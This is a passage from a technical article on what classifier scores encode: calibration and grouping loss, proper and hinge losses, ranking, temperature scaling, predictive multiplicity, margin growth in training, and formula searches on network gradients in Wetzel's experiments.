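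This suggests splitting the error in the probabilities into two parts. Let r(x) be the actual frequency of class 1 among the inputs with the same score as x. Then

E(η̂ − η)² = E(η̂ − r)² + E(r − η)².

The first term on the right measures miscalibration. The second, known as grouping loss, measures the loss from giving the same score to inputs with different probabilities. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, warns that grouping loss is easy to overlook when training and calibrating a classifier.

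B's total of 0.152 is all miscalibration. Of the emails that B scores at 0.99, 60 per cent are spam, compared with 90 per cent of those it scores at 0.51. Anyone with enough labelled emails could measure these frequencies and replace B's scores with them to obtain A. C's total is only 0.0225, but it is all grouping loss. No function of C's score can separate the two groups again, so B retains information that C has lost, even though B's probabilities are much worse.

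Calibration is also easier to check than the conditional probability η. When many inputs have the same or nearly the same score, we can group them and count how often they belong to class 1. But if each input occurs only once, its single label provides little information about η at that input. Good calibration in a test therefore doesn't show how well the classifier distinguishes inputs within a group.

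### How the loss selects the score

Minimising the error rate itself would give no reason to prefer A to B or C. Most training methods minimise a continuous loss instead, and different losses lead to different scores.

To compare them, let the label y be +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0, with a threshold of 0. Many common losses have the form φ(ys), where s is the score, so they depend on whether the score has the same sign as the label and by how much. At an input with conditional probability η, the average loss is

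ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s).

With unlimited data and complete freedom to choose the score at every input, training would minimise this expression separately at each input. The score that minimises it is the loss's target score.

For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), the average loss between s = −1 and s = 1 is 1 − (2η − 1)s. This is a straight line in s, so its minimum is at s = 1 if η is above 1/2 and at s = −1 if η is below 1/2. Going past either end raises the average loss unless η is exactly 0 or 1. The target is therefore the sign of 2η − 1, so an email that is spam with probability 0.6 has the same target as one with probability 0.9.

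For the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), setting the derivative of the average to 0 instead gives 1/(1 + e^(−s)) = η, so the target is the log-odds. The other targets in the table follow in the same way.

| Loss | Target score | Target at η = 0.6 | Target at η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − ys) | sign of 2η − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared hinge, max(0, 1 − ys)² | 2η − 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−ys)) | log-odds | 0.41 | 2.20 |
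| Exponential, e^(−ys) | half the log-odds | 0.20 | 1.10 |

The last three targets are increasing functions of η, so someone who knows the loss can convert each of them back into a probability. The hinge target cannot be converted this way. If a score trained with the hinge loss varies within a class, the variation comes from limited data, the limits of the model or penalties on its weights, and there is no general theoretical reason to read the score as a probability.

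### Proper losses

For predictors that output probabilities, the corresponding idea is a proper loss. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2018) defines a loss as proper if reporting the true η minimises the average loss at every value of η, and strictly proper if no other report does. Log loss and squared error are strictly proper. The logistic loss is log loss applied after converting a log-odds score into a probability.

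The error rate at threshold 1/2 is proper but not strictly proper, because any estimate on the same side of 1/2 as η does as well as η itself. That is why A, B and C tie. The absolute difference between the estimate and a label of 0 or 1 is not proper. Its average is η(1 − η̂) + (1 − η)η̂, which is smallest at η̂ = 1 whenever η is above 1/2, so minimising it produces exaggerated probabilities.

Strict properness identifies the best score, but a score that is only nearly optimal could in principle still be far from η. Agarwal therefore defines strongly proper losses, for which the excess loss is at least a fixed multiple of the squared error in the probability. For log loss, the inequality is

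excess log loss ≥ 2E(η̂ − η)².

C's log loss is 0.063 higher than A's, so C's root-mean-square error is at most 0.178 (it is actually 0.15). The 25 per cent error rate gives no such limit.

Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, prove that a proper loss can give an informative bound on the error in the probabilities only if it is strictly proper. For a broad class of strictly proper losses, they show that this bound can't shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss, so halving the bound requires cutting the excess loss to about a quarter. Strongly proper losses already achieve this rate, so no other loss in the class can improve on it.

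### What the hinge loss gains

The hinge loss discards probabilities, but it can make a classifier faster to run. The support vector machine (SVM), the classifier most closely associated with this loss, scores an input with a weighted sum of its similarities to training examples. Examples with zero weight can be dropped without changing the score. The rest are called support vectors, and having fewer of them leaves fewer similarities to compute.

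Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, show that this saving conflicts with recovering η. Both the saving and the failure to recover η come from a corner in the hinge loss at ys = 1, where the slope jumps from −1 to 0. An example at this corner can have zero weight because 0 is one of the slopes allowed there. The corner also keeps the target score at 1 for every η between 1/2 and 1, so the score can't distinguish those probabilities. The squared hinge loss has no corner, so its target score changes whenever η does. But in any group with mixed labels, the loss then has a nonzero slope at every example, so every example becomes a support vector.

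Bartlett and Tewari also study losses between these extremes. One such loss adds a third of the squared hinge loss to two thirds of the hinge loss. Its target is 4η − 2, cut off at −1 and 1, so it recovers probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. For example, the target for η = 0.6 is 0.4, which converts back to 0.6, but the target for η = 0.9 is 1, which shows only that η is at least 0.75.

Their formula for the fraction of support vectors doesn't cover cases where a constant score is optimal, as it is for the hinge loss in the email example. Adding a third, equally common group with η = 0.1 makes the formula applicable, as long as the inputs vary continuously within each group. For a suitable SVM with unlimited data, the support vectors are then 40 per cent of the training examples under the hinge loss, 60 per cent under the mixture, and all of them under the squared hinge loss.

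Bartlett and Tewari show that recovering η only in a narrow range that matters for some application, such as around 0.2, doesn't keep most of the saving. If a loss of the kind they study makes η recoverable at 0.2, then every example with η between 0.2 and 0.8 becomes a support vector, even if η can't be recovered in the middle of that range. The only way to regain the saving is to shrink the recoverable range from its outer ends.

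### Ranking lies in between

Some uses of a classifier need only a ranking, such as deciding which emails a person should inspect first. Narasimhan and Agarwal measure a ranking's error as the probability that a randomly chosen spam email gets a lower score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, counting a tie as half an error. One minus this error is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common summary of a classifier's performance over all thresholds.

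Any strictly increasing function of η ranks as well as possible. In the email example, A's AUC is 0.7, the maximum. C ties every pair and gets 0.5. B ranks the groups backwards and gets 0.3, despite making the best possible decisions at threshold 1/2. Good decisions at one threshold therefore don't guarantee a good ranking.

A good ranking doesn't determine the decisions either without a threshold. Scores of 3 for emails without links and 7 for those with links would rank the emails perfectly even if the true probabilities of spam were 0.2 and 0.4, in which case the best filter would let everything through.

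With accurate probabilities, a person can rank inputs by η̂ or make decisions by comparing η̂ with whatever threshold the costs require. Narasimhan and Agarwal prove that a good ranking can also lead to good decisions and good probabilities, but only with labelled data. The labels are needed to choose the threshold with the lowest cost, or to fit an increasing function that converts scores into estimates of η. The standard way to fit this function is isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring groups whenever their observed frequencies are out of order.

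If ρ is the ranking's excess error over the best possible ranking, and p is the overall frequency of class 1, the resulting probabilities satisfy

E(η̂ − η)² ≤ √(8p(1 − p)ρ)

when the conversion uses the true distribution. A perfect ranking has ρ = 0 and therefore yields η exactly. For imperfect rankings the bound can be very loose. C is already calibrated and has ρ = 0.2, so the bound allows a mean squared error of 0.55, but the actual value is 0.0225.

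Isotonic regression can't correct the order of B's scores. B gives its lower score to the group with more spam, so the observed frequency of spam falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as the score rises. Isotonic regression can only fit a function that never decreases, so the closest it can get is to give both groups 0.75, which turns B into C. Using the observed frequency at each score instead would turn B into A, but that requires enough labels at every score, and there are rarely enough when a score has thousands of distinct values.

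When the conversion uses a sample of n labelled inputs, the bound gains extra terms that shrink roughly like 1/√n, apart from a logarithm, regardless of the number of input variables. Learning η from scratch can be much slower in high dimensions. But the constants are so large that the bound for probabilities is too loose to be useful until n exceeds 200,000. Narasimhan and Agarwal's experiments give better support for conversion with small samples, since converting a good ranking worked better than learning a new model from the same limited data.

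### Recovering probabilities from many decisions

Narasimhan and Agarwal note that a single classification model can't generally be converted into a probability estimator. A family of classifiers trained for different costs can be. The best classifier for cost t reports class 1 exactly when η is above t. For an email with η = 0.6, it reports spam for every t below 0.6 and legitimate for every t above. The total length of the interval on which it reports spam is therefore η itself:

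η(x) = ∫₀¹ 1[η(x) > t] dt.

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In practice, a finite number of classifiers approximates the integral. Suppose there are ten, at t = 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, and each makes the best decision. Six of them classify an email without a link as spam, which gives an estimate of 0.6. Nine classify an email with a link as spam, which gives 0.9.

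Imperfect classifiers still give useful estimates. A wrong decision at cost t adds |η − t| to the expected cost, so deciding wrongly at all thresholds between η and η̂ adds (η̂ − η)²/2 in total. If the decisions at different thresholds contradict each other, the total can only be larger for the same error in η̂. It follows that

E(η̂ − η)² ≤ 2 × (excess cost, averaged over all t from 0 to 1).

Therefore, if each classifier makes nearly optimal decisions for its own weighting of false positives and false negatives, the classifiers together contain nearly all the information about the probability, even if none of them has a meaningful score.

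*Estimating Class Membership Probabilities using Classifier Learners* (Langford and Zadrozny, 2005) uses classifiers to estimate probabilities with a method called the probing reduction, which Tasche finds reduces information loss. *Probability estimation for large-margin classifiers* (Wang, Shen and Liu, 2008) estimates probabilities with SVMs and similar methods that aim directly at the boundary. It trains a sequence of classifiers, each with a different weighting of the two classes, and uses their decisions to bracket the probability. If the classifier at t = 0.55 classifies a message as spam and the one at t = 0.65 doesn't, η should lie between the two values. Separately trained classifiers can contradict each other, for example by classifying a message as spam at 0.65 but not at 0.55. *Non-crossing large-margin probability estimation and its application to robust SVM via preconditioning*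 (Wu and Liu, 2011) develops a version that addresses these contradictions, known as crossings.

This kind of recovery requires training again on labelled data for each cost, rather than moving the threshold of one finished classifier. An observer who moves B's threshold from 0 to 1 and adds up the decisions recovers B's own values, 0.99 and 0.51, rather than the true probabilities, because the integral returns whatever quantity the threshold is applied to.

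### How noise reveals magnitudes

Labels are decisions too, in the sense that each one takes one of two values, yet logistic regression can learn a finely graded score from them. It can do so because the labels are noisy. Consider a model in which an input x has the label

y = 1[βx + ε > 0],

where β is an unknown positive number and ε is random noise with a symmetric distribution around 0. Without the noise, the label is 1 whenever x is positive, and β = 0.1 gives the same labels as β = 100.

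With noise, a small positive value of βx produces some labels of 0, and a large value produces few. Suppose that ε has a logistic distribution with scale σ, which measures how widely it spreads. Then

η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−βx/σ)).

If β/σ = 2, the label is 1 about 73 per cent of the time at x = 0.5 and 88 per cent at x = 1. Because the noise makes these frequencies depend on the size of the score, an observer with enough labels can estimate them and take their log-odds to recover βx/σ.

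The observer still can't identify β separately from σ. The pairs (β, σ) = (2, 1) and (4, 2) give the same frequencies at every x, because doubling both β and the noise doubles the sum without changing its sign. Logistic regression fixes σ at 1, so its coefficients measure the signal's strength relative to the noise. Noise distributions with other known shapes work the same way, with a different curve in place of the logistic one.

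The noise has to enter after the score and before the threshold. If an observer instead adds random noise u to the input of a deterministic classifier that reports 1[βx > 0], the output becomes 1[β(x + u) > 0], which depends only on the sign of x + u. The output frequencies then show how far x lies from the boundary relative to the size of the noise, but they contain no information about β. Repeating the same query doesn't help, because a deterministic classifier gives the same answer each time. Repeated queries would reveal the probabilities of a classifier that draws its reported class at random from them.

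How much the labels reveal depends on whether the shape of the noise is known. In 1985, the economist Charles Manski analysed the same model with several input variables and a score β·x = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d. He assumed only that the noise has median 0 at every input, so its shape could be unknown and could vary between inputs. Under this assumption, η(x) is above 1/2 exactly when β·x is positive, so the label frequencies determine the boundary. Manski showed that this identifies β up to a positive factor if the inputs vary enough. In particular, the inputs must not all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, and at least one variable with a nonzero coefficient must be able to take any real value, whatever the values of the others.

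For two variables, an observer could then distinguish β = (1, 2) from (1, 3), because their boundaries have different slopes, but not from (2, 4). The condition on the inputs matters because, with only finitely many inputs, a small change in β may not move the boundary past any of them. For example, the weights of the three voters, 49, 49 and 2, can change a lot without changing any decision.

Manski's assumption allows so little to be inferred about the score because noise that varies with the input can offset changes in the score. Multiplying the score and the noise by the same positive function k(x) leaves every label unchanged, and the noise still has median 0. So even exact label frequencies can't distinguish the original score from k(x) times that score unless something else restricts the noise or the form of the score. Manski restricts the score to be linear, which leaves only a constant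 factor undetermined.

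## Measurements: what scores trained classifiers learn

Dividing all of a network's logits by the same positive number T, called the temperature, changes the network's confidence (the probability it assigns to the class it reports) but not the class itself. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call this temperature scaling and use it to correct networks that are too confident. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The confidence falls towards 1/K as T grows, where K is the number of classes, and rises towards 1 as T shrinks towards 0.

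With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive constant T, so it keeps the ranking of inputs. With more classes, it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence.

| Input | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| B | 8, 7.2, 0 | 0.690 | 0.592 |

A has two weak competitors to its top class, while B has one strong competitor and one negligible one. Raising the temperature T shifts more probability to A's competitors than to B's. If a hospital sends the least confident diagnoses to a doctor, the choice of T can therefore change which patients the doctor sees, even though every diagnosis stays the same.

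Changing the temperature leaves the decisions the same only if the system reports the class with the largest logit. Many language models instead draw each word at random according to its probability, so a higher temperature changes the text they produce.

### Expected calibration error

Guo and colleagues call a network perfectly calibrated if, among inputs with confidence p, it reports the right class for a fraction p. This concerns only the reported class, so it demands less than calibration of every class probability. To measure it with a finite test set, they sort the predictions into M equal intervals of confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE),

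ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n)·|accₘ − confₘ|,

where nₘ of the n predictions fall into interval m, accₘ is the fraction of these that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.95 on 60 images and gets 51 of them right, which is 85 per cent. On another 40 images its average confidence is 0.7 and it gets 28 right, which is 70 per cent. The ECE is 0.6 · 0.10 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.06, or 6 per cent.

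The ECE depends on the width of the intervals. With 15 intervals, confidences of 0.81 and 0.86 fall into the same one. If half the predictions have confidence 0.81 and are right 86 per cent of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.86 and are right 81 per cent of the time, the errors cancel and the ECE is 0. With intervals narrow enough to separate the two halves, the ECE would be 5 per cent. But narrower intervals contain fewer predictions, so chance deviations are larger. Even for a perfectly calibrated network, the gap between confidence and accuracy over 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 will average about 3 percentage points.

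A low ECE doesn't require informative probabilities either. Score C in the email example is 0.75 for every email, and its ECE is 0. Because the ECE is an average, it can hide a large error in an interval with few examples, so Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any interval.

### Before and after temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues measured the ECE of image and text classifiers using 15 intervals. They then chose the T that minimised the log loss on held-out labelled examples, without changing the network's weights. Finding the best T takes a fraction of a second.

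| Network | Data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| Deep averaging network | 20 News | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Deep averaging network | Reuters | 0.85% | 0.91% |

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a 1998 design, with recent networks such as ResNet and DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Dividing its logits by a single fitted number removed most of this error. When they fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal, so most of the measured miscalibration came from logits that were too large by a common factor.

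More flexible corrections could make calibration or accuracy worse. One method multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant to each. For CIFAR-100, this requires fitting 10,100 numbers to 5,000 held-out images, and it raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49 per cent. Methods that replace confidences interval by interval usually improved calibration but tended to change some decisions and reduce accuracy.

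Temperature scaling can't remove every error in the probabilities. In a two-class problem it leaves the level sets of the score unchanged, so the grouping loss stays the same. The probabilities can still be far from η when the ECE after scaling is near 0.

Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, as did networks trained with less weight decay, though they don't claim to have established causes. They also tracked a ResNet during training on CIFAR-100 and found that, late in training, its log loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29 to 27 per cent. A network that already classifies almost all training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. On new images, this extra confidence raises log loss whenever the decision is wrong.

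These measurements are of networks from 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other studies confirmed some of the findings, and that a large comparison from 2019 found that both accuracy and calibration got worse when the test data differed from the training data. A temperature fitted on data similar to the training data may therefore be wrong for data that differs from it. The paper also uses temperature scaling to compare families of models, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in their calibration.

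### Why post-training can raise confidence

Language models first learn to predict text, usually by minimising log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. Post-training then adjusts the model, often by rewarding good answers. A small calculation shows how such rewards can damage calibration.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the first is right with probability η, and the model chooses it with probability p. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is

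ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p).

This is linear in p, so whenever η is above 1/2, the best choice is p = 1. This optimum exaggerates the probability, as does the optimum for the absolute difference between an estimate and a label.

Post-training methods often include a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, setting the derivative to 0 gives

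new log-odds = old log-odds + (2η − 1)/β.

If a model starts with p = η and β = 0.1, then for η = 0.6 the log-odds rise from 0.41 to 2.41 and p rises from 0.6 to 0.917. For η = 0.9, p rises to 0.99996. The preferred answer stays the same in both cases, and the new log-odds still increase with η, so the model has lost calibration but not information. However, no single temperature restores both probabilities, because the first requires T = 5.9 and the second T = 4.6.

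Real post-training differs from this calculation in many ways. Rewards often measure what people like rather than what is correct, and training doesn't reach the exact optimum. The calculation still identifies the cause to look for, which is a reward for right answers but not for accurate probabilities. If the model states a probability and a strictly proper loss determines its reward, the true probability again has the highest expected reward.

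### Equal accuracy, different probabilities

Temperature scaling gives one network many sets of probabilities. Separately trained models with equal overall accuracy can assign the same person different probabilities, and even different classes. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose a bank predicts default from two yes-or-no facts about each applicant, a and b. The four combinations are equally common. Model 1 uses only a, and model 2 uses only b.

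| Applicant | True probability of default | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a nor b | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only a | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Only b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both models are calibrated. For example, applicants with feature *a* default 70 per cent of the time on average, as model 1 predicts. Both models classify 70 per cent of applicants correctly at a threshold of 1/2, and no classifier that uses *a* and *b* can do better. Yet the two models make different decisions for half of all applicants, and their predicted probabilities for those applicants differ by 0.4. The bank cannot use accuracy or ECE to choose between the models, because they are equal on both.

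Log loss doesn't distinguish these two models either, since both score 0.611. The true probabilities would score 0.509, which shows that both models are missing information. Averaging the two models lowers the log loss to 0.567, but the average is miscalibrated even though both models are calibrated. It correctly gives 0.5 to applicants with exactly one of the facts, but it gives 0.3 and 0.7 to the other two groups, where the true values are 0.1 and 0.9.

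If two models both have close to the lowest possible log loss, their probabilities can't differ much on average. The excess log loss is at least twice the mean squared error in the probability, so if each model's log loss exceeds the minimum by at most δ, each has a mean squared error of at most δ/2. The root-mean-square difference between the two models' probabilities is then at most √(2δ). For δ = 0.01 this is 0.14, and at most 8 per cent of people can receive probabilities that differ by 0.5 or more. Nearly optimal accuracy doesn't limit the difference in this way. In practice nobody knows the minimum log loss, so a bank can't tell from the log loss alone how small δ is.

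### How training pushes boundary and score

Guo observed that confidence keeps rising after the training examples are classified correctly. This has a mathematical explanation in the simplest case, a linear score w·x with threshold 0. If w classifies every training example correctly, then so does 2w, which doubles every score and lowers the loss. No finite w minimises the loss, so the weights grow for as long as training continues.

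The direction of w also changes, which moves the boundary. Once the weights are large, the training examples closest to the boundary contribute almost all of the loss, so the easiest way to reduce it is to move the boundary away from them. In 2018, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example.

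Two training examples are enough to follow the process. Let (1, 0) belong to class 1 and (0, −3) to class 0, start with both weights at 0, and use the exponential loss with very small steps. After training time t, the weights are

w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = log(1 + 9t)/3.

| Training time | w₁ | w₂ | w₁/w₂ | Distance from boundary to nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
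| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.04 | 2.28 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 5.34 | 2.59 | 0.93 |
| Limit | unbounded | unbounded | 3 | 0.95 |

Between times 1,000 and 1,000,000, the boundary rotates by less than 3 degrees, but the score of the first example doubles. Late training therefore has nearly the same effect as halving the temperature. Someone who compared only the decisions at the two times would see almost no change. This result also fits the finding that networks with more weight decay were better calibrated, since a penalty on the weights stops this growth in the scores.

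The known results for deep networks are weaker. In 2020, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li published a partial extension to networks in which multiplying all weights by a positive number c multiplies the score by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without constant terms have this property. Because rescaling the weights also rescales the margins, Lyu and Li divided the smallest training margin, measured in units of the score, by the same power of the size of the weights. They proved that, with infinitely small training steps and a low enough training loss, a smoothed version of this ratio never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches points that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum, which roughly means that the slope there is zero, but the margin at such a point may not be the largest possible.

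The level sets of a linear score are all parallel to the boundary, so the boundary's direction determines them, but a deep network's boundary doesn't determine its other level sets. The margin depends only on scores at the training examples and constrains the score elsewhere only indirectly, by favouring functions that need small weights.

Scores also depend on the architecture. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so along a straight line away from the data, the score eventually becomes a linear function of distance. Unless the slope is 0, the score's magnitude grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1, even where η is 1/2.

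### Wetzel's six boundaries

Wetzel tested whether the score of a trained network also contains the formula that separates the classes. For each of six formulas, he drew 10,000 random points and labelled them by whether the formula's value was above a threshold. He added multiplicative noise of 1 per cent. He trained a network to classify the points, using two hidden layers of 1,000 ELUs each (the ELU is a smoothed relative of the ReLU). To reduce overfitting, he used weight decay, early stopping and dropout, which switches off a random 20 per cent of hidden units at each training step.

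He then removed the final sigmoid to get the log-odds score, computed its gradient at each point, and scaled each gradient to length 1. He left out points where the network's probability was below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, so the search covered only log-odds between about −9.2 and 9.2. The genetic search for a formula with matching gradients could use the input variables, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sine and the exponential, and the formula's tree could have at most 30 nodes.

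| Experiment | Class 1 | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| 2 | x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | −0.712x₁ + x₂ |
| 3 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| 4 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after rescaling |
| 5 | x₁·exp(−(x₂² + x₃²)/2) > 0.2 | x₁·exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
| 6 | x₁x₂/((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) |

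Wetzel calls the formulas in experiments 1 and 3 correct and those in experiments 2 and 4, once transformed, very good approximations. In experiment 5, the constant in the exponent came out as 0.479 instead of 0.5, and in experiment 6 the search returned a difference instead of a ratio. For comparison, he ran the same kind of search directly on the labels, with a hinge loss and no neural network. This search found the exact boundary in experiments 1, 3 and 4, and nothing meaningful in the other three.

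The search returns a series of formulas that trade simplicity against accuracy, and the table lists those closest to the known answer. The error often dropped most sharply at the right formula, so looking for the sharpest drop would help someone who didn't know the answer. In experiment 5, however, the error changed little around the right formula, so this rule would have missed it.

### A straight line in place of a hyperbola

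In experiment 2, the search returned a linear formula for a quadratic boundary. Wetzel divides −0.712x₁ + x₂ by 0.712, squares it and gives the result as x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is a good approximation of the true quadratic. But squaring the printed formula after this division gives a cross term of −2.81x₁x₂. At (1, 1), the resulting square is 0.16, while the true quadratic is 6.

If the linear formula should have been 0.712x₁ + x₂, its square has the coefficients that Wetzel reports, and its value at (1, 1) is 5.78. Even then, the match can't be exact. The true quadratic factors into (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂), which is negative between the lines where the factors are 0, while a square is never negative. The true boundary is a hyperbola, but the squared formula gives a pair of parallel lines. The two boundaries classify (6, −6) differently, since the quadratic is 0 there and the square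 is 5.9.

Squaring also does not preserve a concept under Wetzel's own definition, unless the formula keeps the same sign on all the data. With the corrected sign, the linear formula is 2.1 at (3, 0), 0 at (0, 0) and −2.1 at (−3, 0). The first and last points belong to class 1 and the middle one to class 0, so no single threshold on the linear formula can classify all three correctly.

The result makes more sense if all the sampled inputs were positive. The gradient of the quadratic is (2x₁ + 3x₂, 3x₁ + 4x₂), and for positive inputs its second component is always between 1.33 and 1.5 times the first. For the corrected linear formula, the ratio is 1.40, so its gradient points within 2 degrees of the true one for all such inputs. Squaring is also invertible on positive values. Wetzel's description of the data doesn't give the ranges, but if the inputs were positive, a search that rewards short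 formulas could easily return the linear one. That formula would then be an approximation that works on the sampled region rather than the quadratic itself.

Experiment 4 contains a smaller error. Wetzel again describes dividing by a number, here 0.32, and squaring. But if the search returned 0.32·exp(x₁ − x₂) − x₃, division alone gives the reported formula, with a coefficient of 1/0.32 = 3.125, which is within about half a per cent of π.

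### A ratio and a difference

Wetzel regards experiment 6 as a failure to learn division and suggests that the network used a Taylor approximation, which replaces a function by a simpler one near a given point. There is a more direct explanation. Write a for x₁x₂ and D for the sum of squares in the denominator. Since D is positive, a/D is above 1 exactly when a − D is above 0, so the two formulas have the same decision boundary everywhere, not just near one point. In the notation for scores that share a boundary,

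a/D − 1 = k·(a − D), with k = 1/D.

The scores a/D and a − D rank inputs differently. The gradient of a/D points along ∇a − (a/D)∇D, while the gradient of a − D is ∇a − ∇D. The two gradients point in the same direction on the boundary, where a/D = 1. Where a/D = 2, the ratio gives ∇D twice as much weight as the difference does.

If the search described the network correctly, the network learned the boundary but not the ratio used to produce the labels. Training did little to favor the ratio, because without noise "a/D > 1" and "a − D > 0" give identical labels. The difference a − D may also be easier for a network with a penalty on its weights, since a/D becomes arbitrarily large as D approaches 0 and a − D doesn't.

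### Why the score follows a formula away from the boundary

In experiment 1, the network's score was almost a linear function of the true formula, even away from the boundary. Wetzel leaves open why the relationship holds there. The labels alone can't explain it, because without noise the scores g and g·(1 + x₁²) from the ellipse example give the same labels. A network trained on those labels would learn the same score whichever formula the experimenter had in mind.

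Noise adds some information. If the noise multiplies the value of the formula g, the label probability depends only on g, and the log-odds that minimise the logistic loss increase with g. But noise of 1 per cent leaves the labels uncertain only where g is within about 3 per cent of the threshold. If the points in experiment 1 came from a square from −2 to 2 on each axis, only about 80 of the 10,000 would fall into this band. For the rest, the labels show only which side of the boundary each point is on.

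If the noise multiplies the inputs instead, its effect on g is about 0.020 where the ellipse crosses the axes but only 0.014 at (0.71, 0.5). The same value of g therefore corresponds to different log-odds at different places, so the noise doesn't favour learning g even within the band. Wetzel doesn't specify which kind of noise he used.

The more likely explanation is therefore that training tends to produce smooth scores. Smooth units, weight decay, dropout and early stopping all discourage sharp changes in the score, and a low-degree polynomial like x₁² + 2x₂² is about as smooth as a score with that boundary can be. The experimenter had also chosen a short formula, and the search could only return short ones. Researchers could test this explanation by creating labels from more complicated formulas with known simple equivalents. Experiment 6 accidentally came close to this test, and the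 search returned the simpler equivalent.

In Wetzel's seventh experiment, the data allowed more than one boundary. Both x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were above 1 in class 1 and below 1 in class 0. A formula search on the labels returned x₁x₂. The same search on the network's gradients returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, which correlated strongly with the network's score, while neither product alone did. Both formulas separate the given data, but they disagree on some inputs that the data left out. For example, if x₁x₂ = 1.5 and x₃x₄ = 0.1, the first formula assigns class 1 because the product is above 1, but the second assigns class 0 because the sum is below 2. Unlike in experiment 6, testing on a wider range of inputs could have distinguished the two classifiers without access to their scores.

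### Hidden neurons trained on pairs

Patel and Wetzel applied the search to hidden neurons in Siamese networks, which learn to map similar inputs to similar internal values. Each training example has three inputs: an anchor A, a positive example P that shares some property with A, and a negative example N that generally doesn't. The loss is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between the internal values and α is a positive constant. It is 0 once the negative example is farther from the anchor than the positive one by at least α. The internal layer had only one neuron, so each input received a single number.

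In the experiments with moving particles, A and P were two measurements of position and velocity from one trajectory, and N came from another. A particle's energy stays constant along its trajectory, so a neuron that computes energy can solve the task. The other experiments used matrices, electromagnetic fields and events in spacetime, and produced positive examples with transformations that leave certain quantities unchanged. Patel and Wetzel report that all twelve searches found the correct expression, up to harmless changes such as a constant factor. For the energy ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴, for instance, the search returned v² + x² + 0.513x⁴, close to twice the true formula. As in Wetzel's first set of experiments, they selected from each series the formula nearest to the known answer.

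This success doesn't answer the question about classifiers, because positive pairs provide different information from class labels. A class label shows which side of one level set an input is on, while a positive pair shows that two inputs should be on the same level set, and there are such pairs at every energy. For a particle moving in one dimension, the inputs are points in a plane and each trajectory is a curve. If a neuron is constant along these curves, its gradient must be perpendicular to them, as the gradient of energy is, so the two gradients point in the same or opposite directions wherever both are nonzero. Training on pairs therefore directly favours the right gradient directions throughout the data, but training on labels from a single threshold does not.

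More than one conserved quantity can still solve the task. Replacing a matrix A with MAM⁻¹, for an invertible matrix M, preserves both its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) and its determinant. Networks trained on such pairs usually learned the trace. To make them learn the determinant, Patel and Wetzel gave all three matrices in each example the same trace, so that the trace no longer helped to distinguish them. In the experiment with a particle moving in two dimensions, energy and angular momentum were both conserved, and the neuron encoded angular momentum.

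## Theory: what a fixed input-output map leaves open about internal features

Patel and Wetzel could read the hidden neurons whose formulas they wanted to find. Suppose instead that an observer knows only the exact output of the predictor f = c ∘ h for every possible input. If anything about the representation h is still unknown, it is because f doesn't determine it.

### A criterion for identifiable properties

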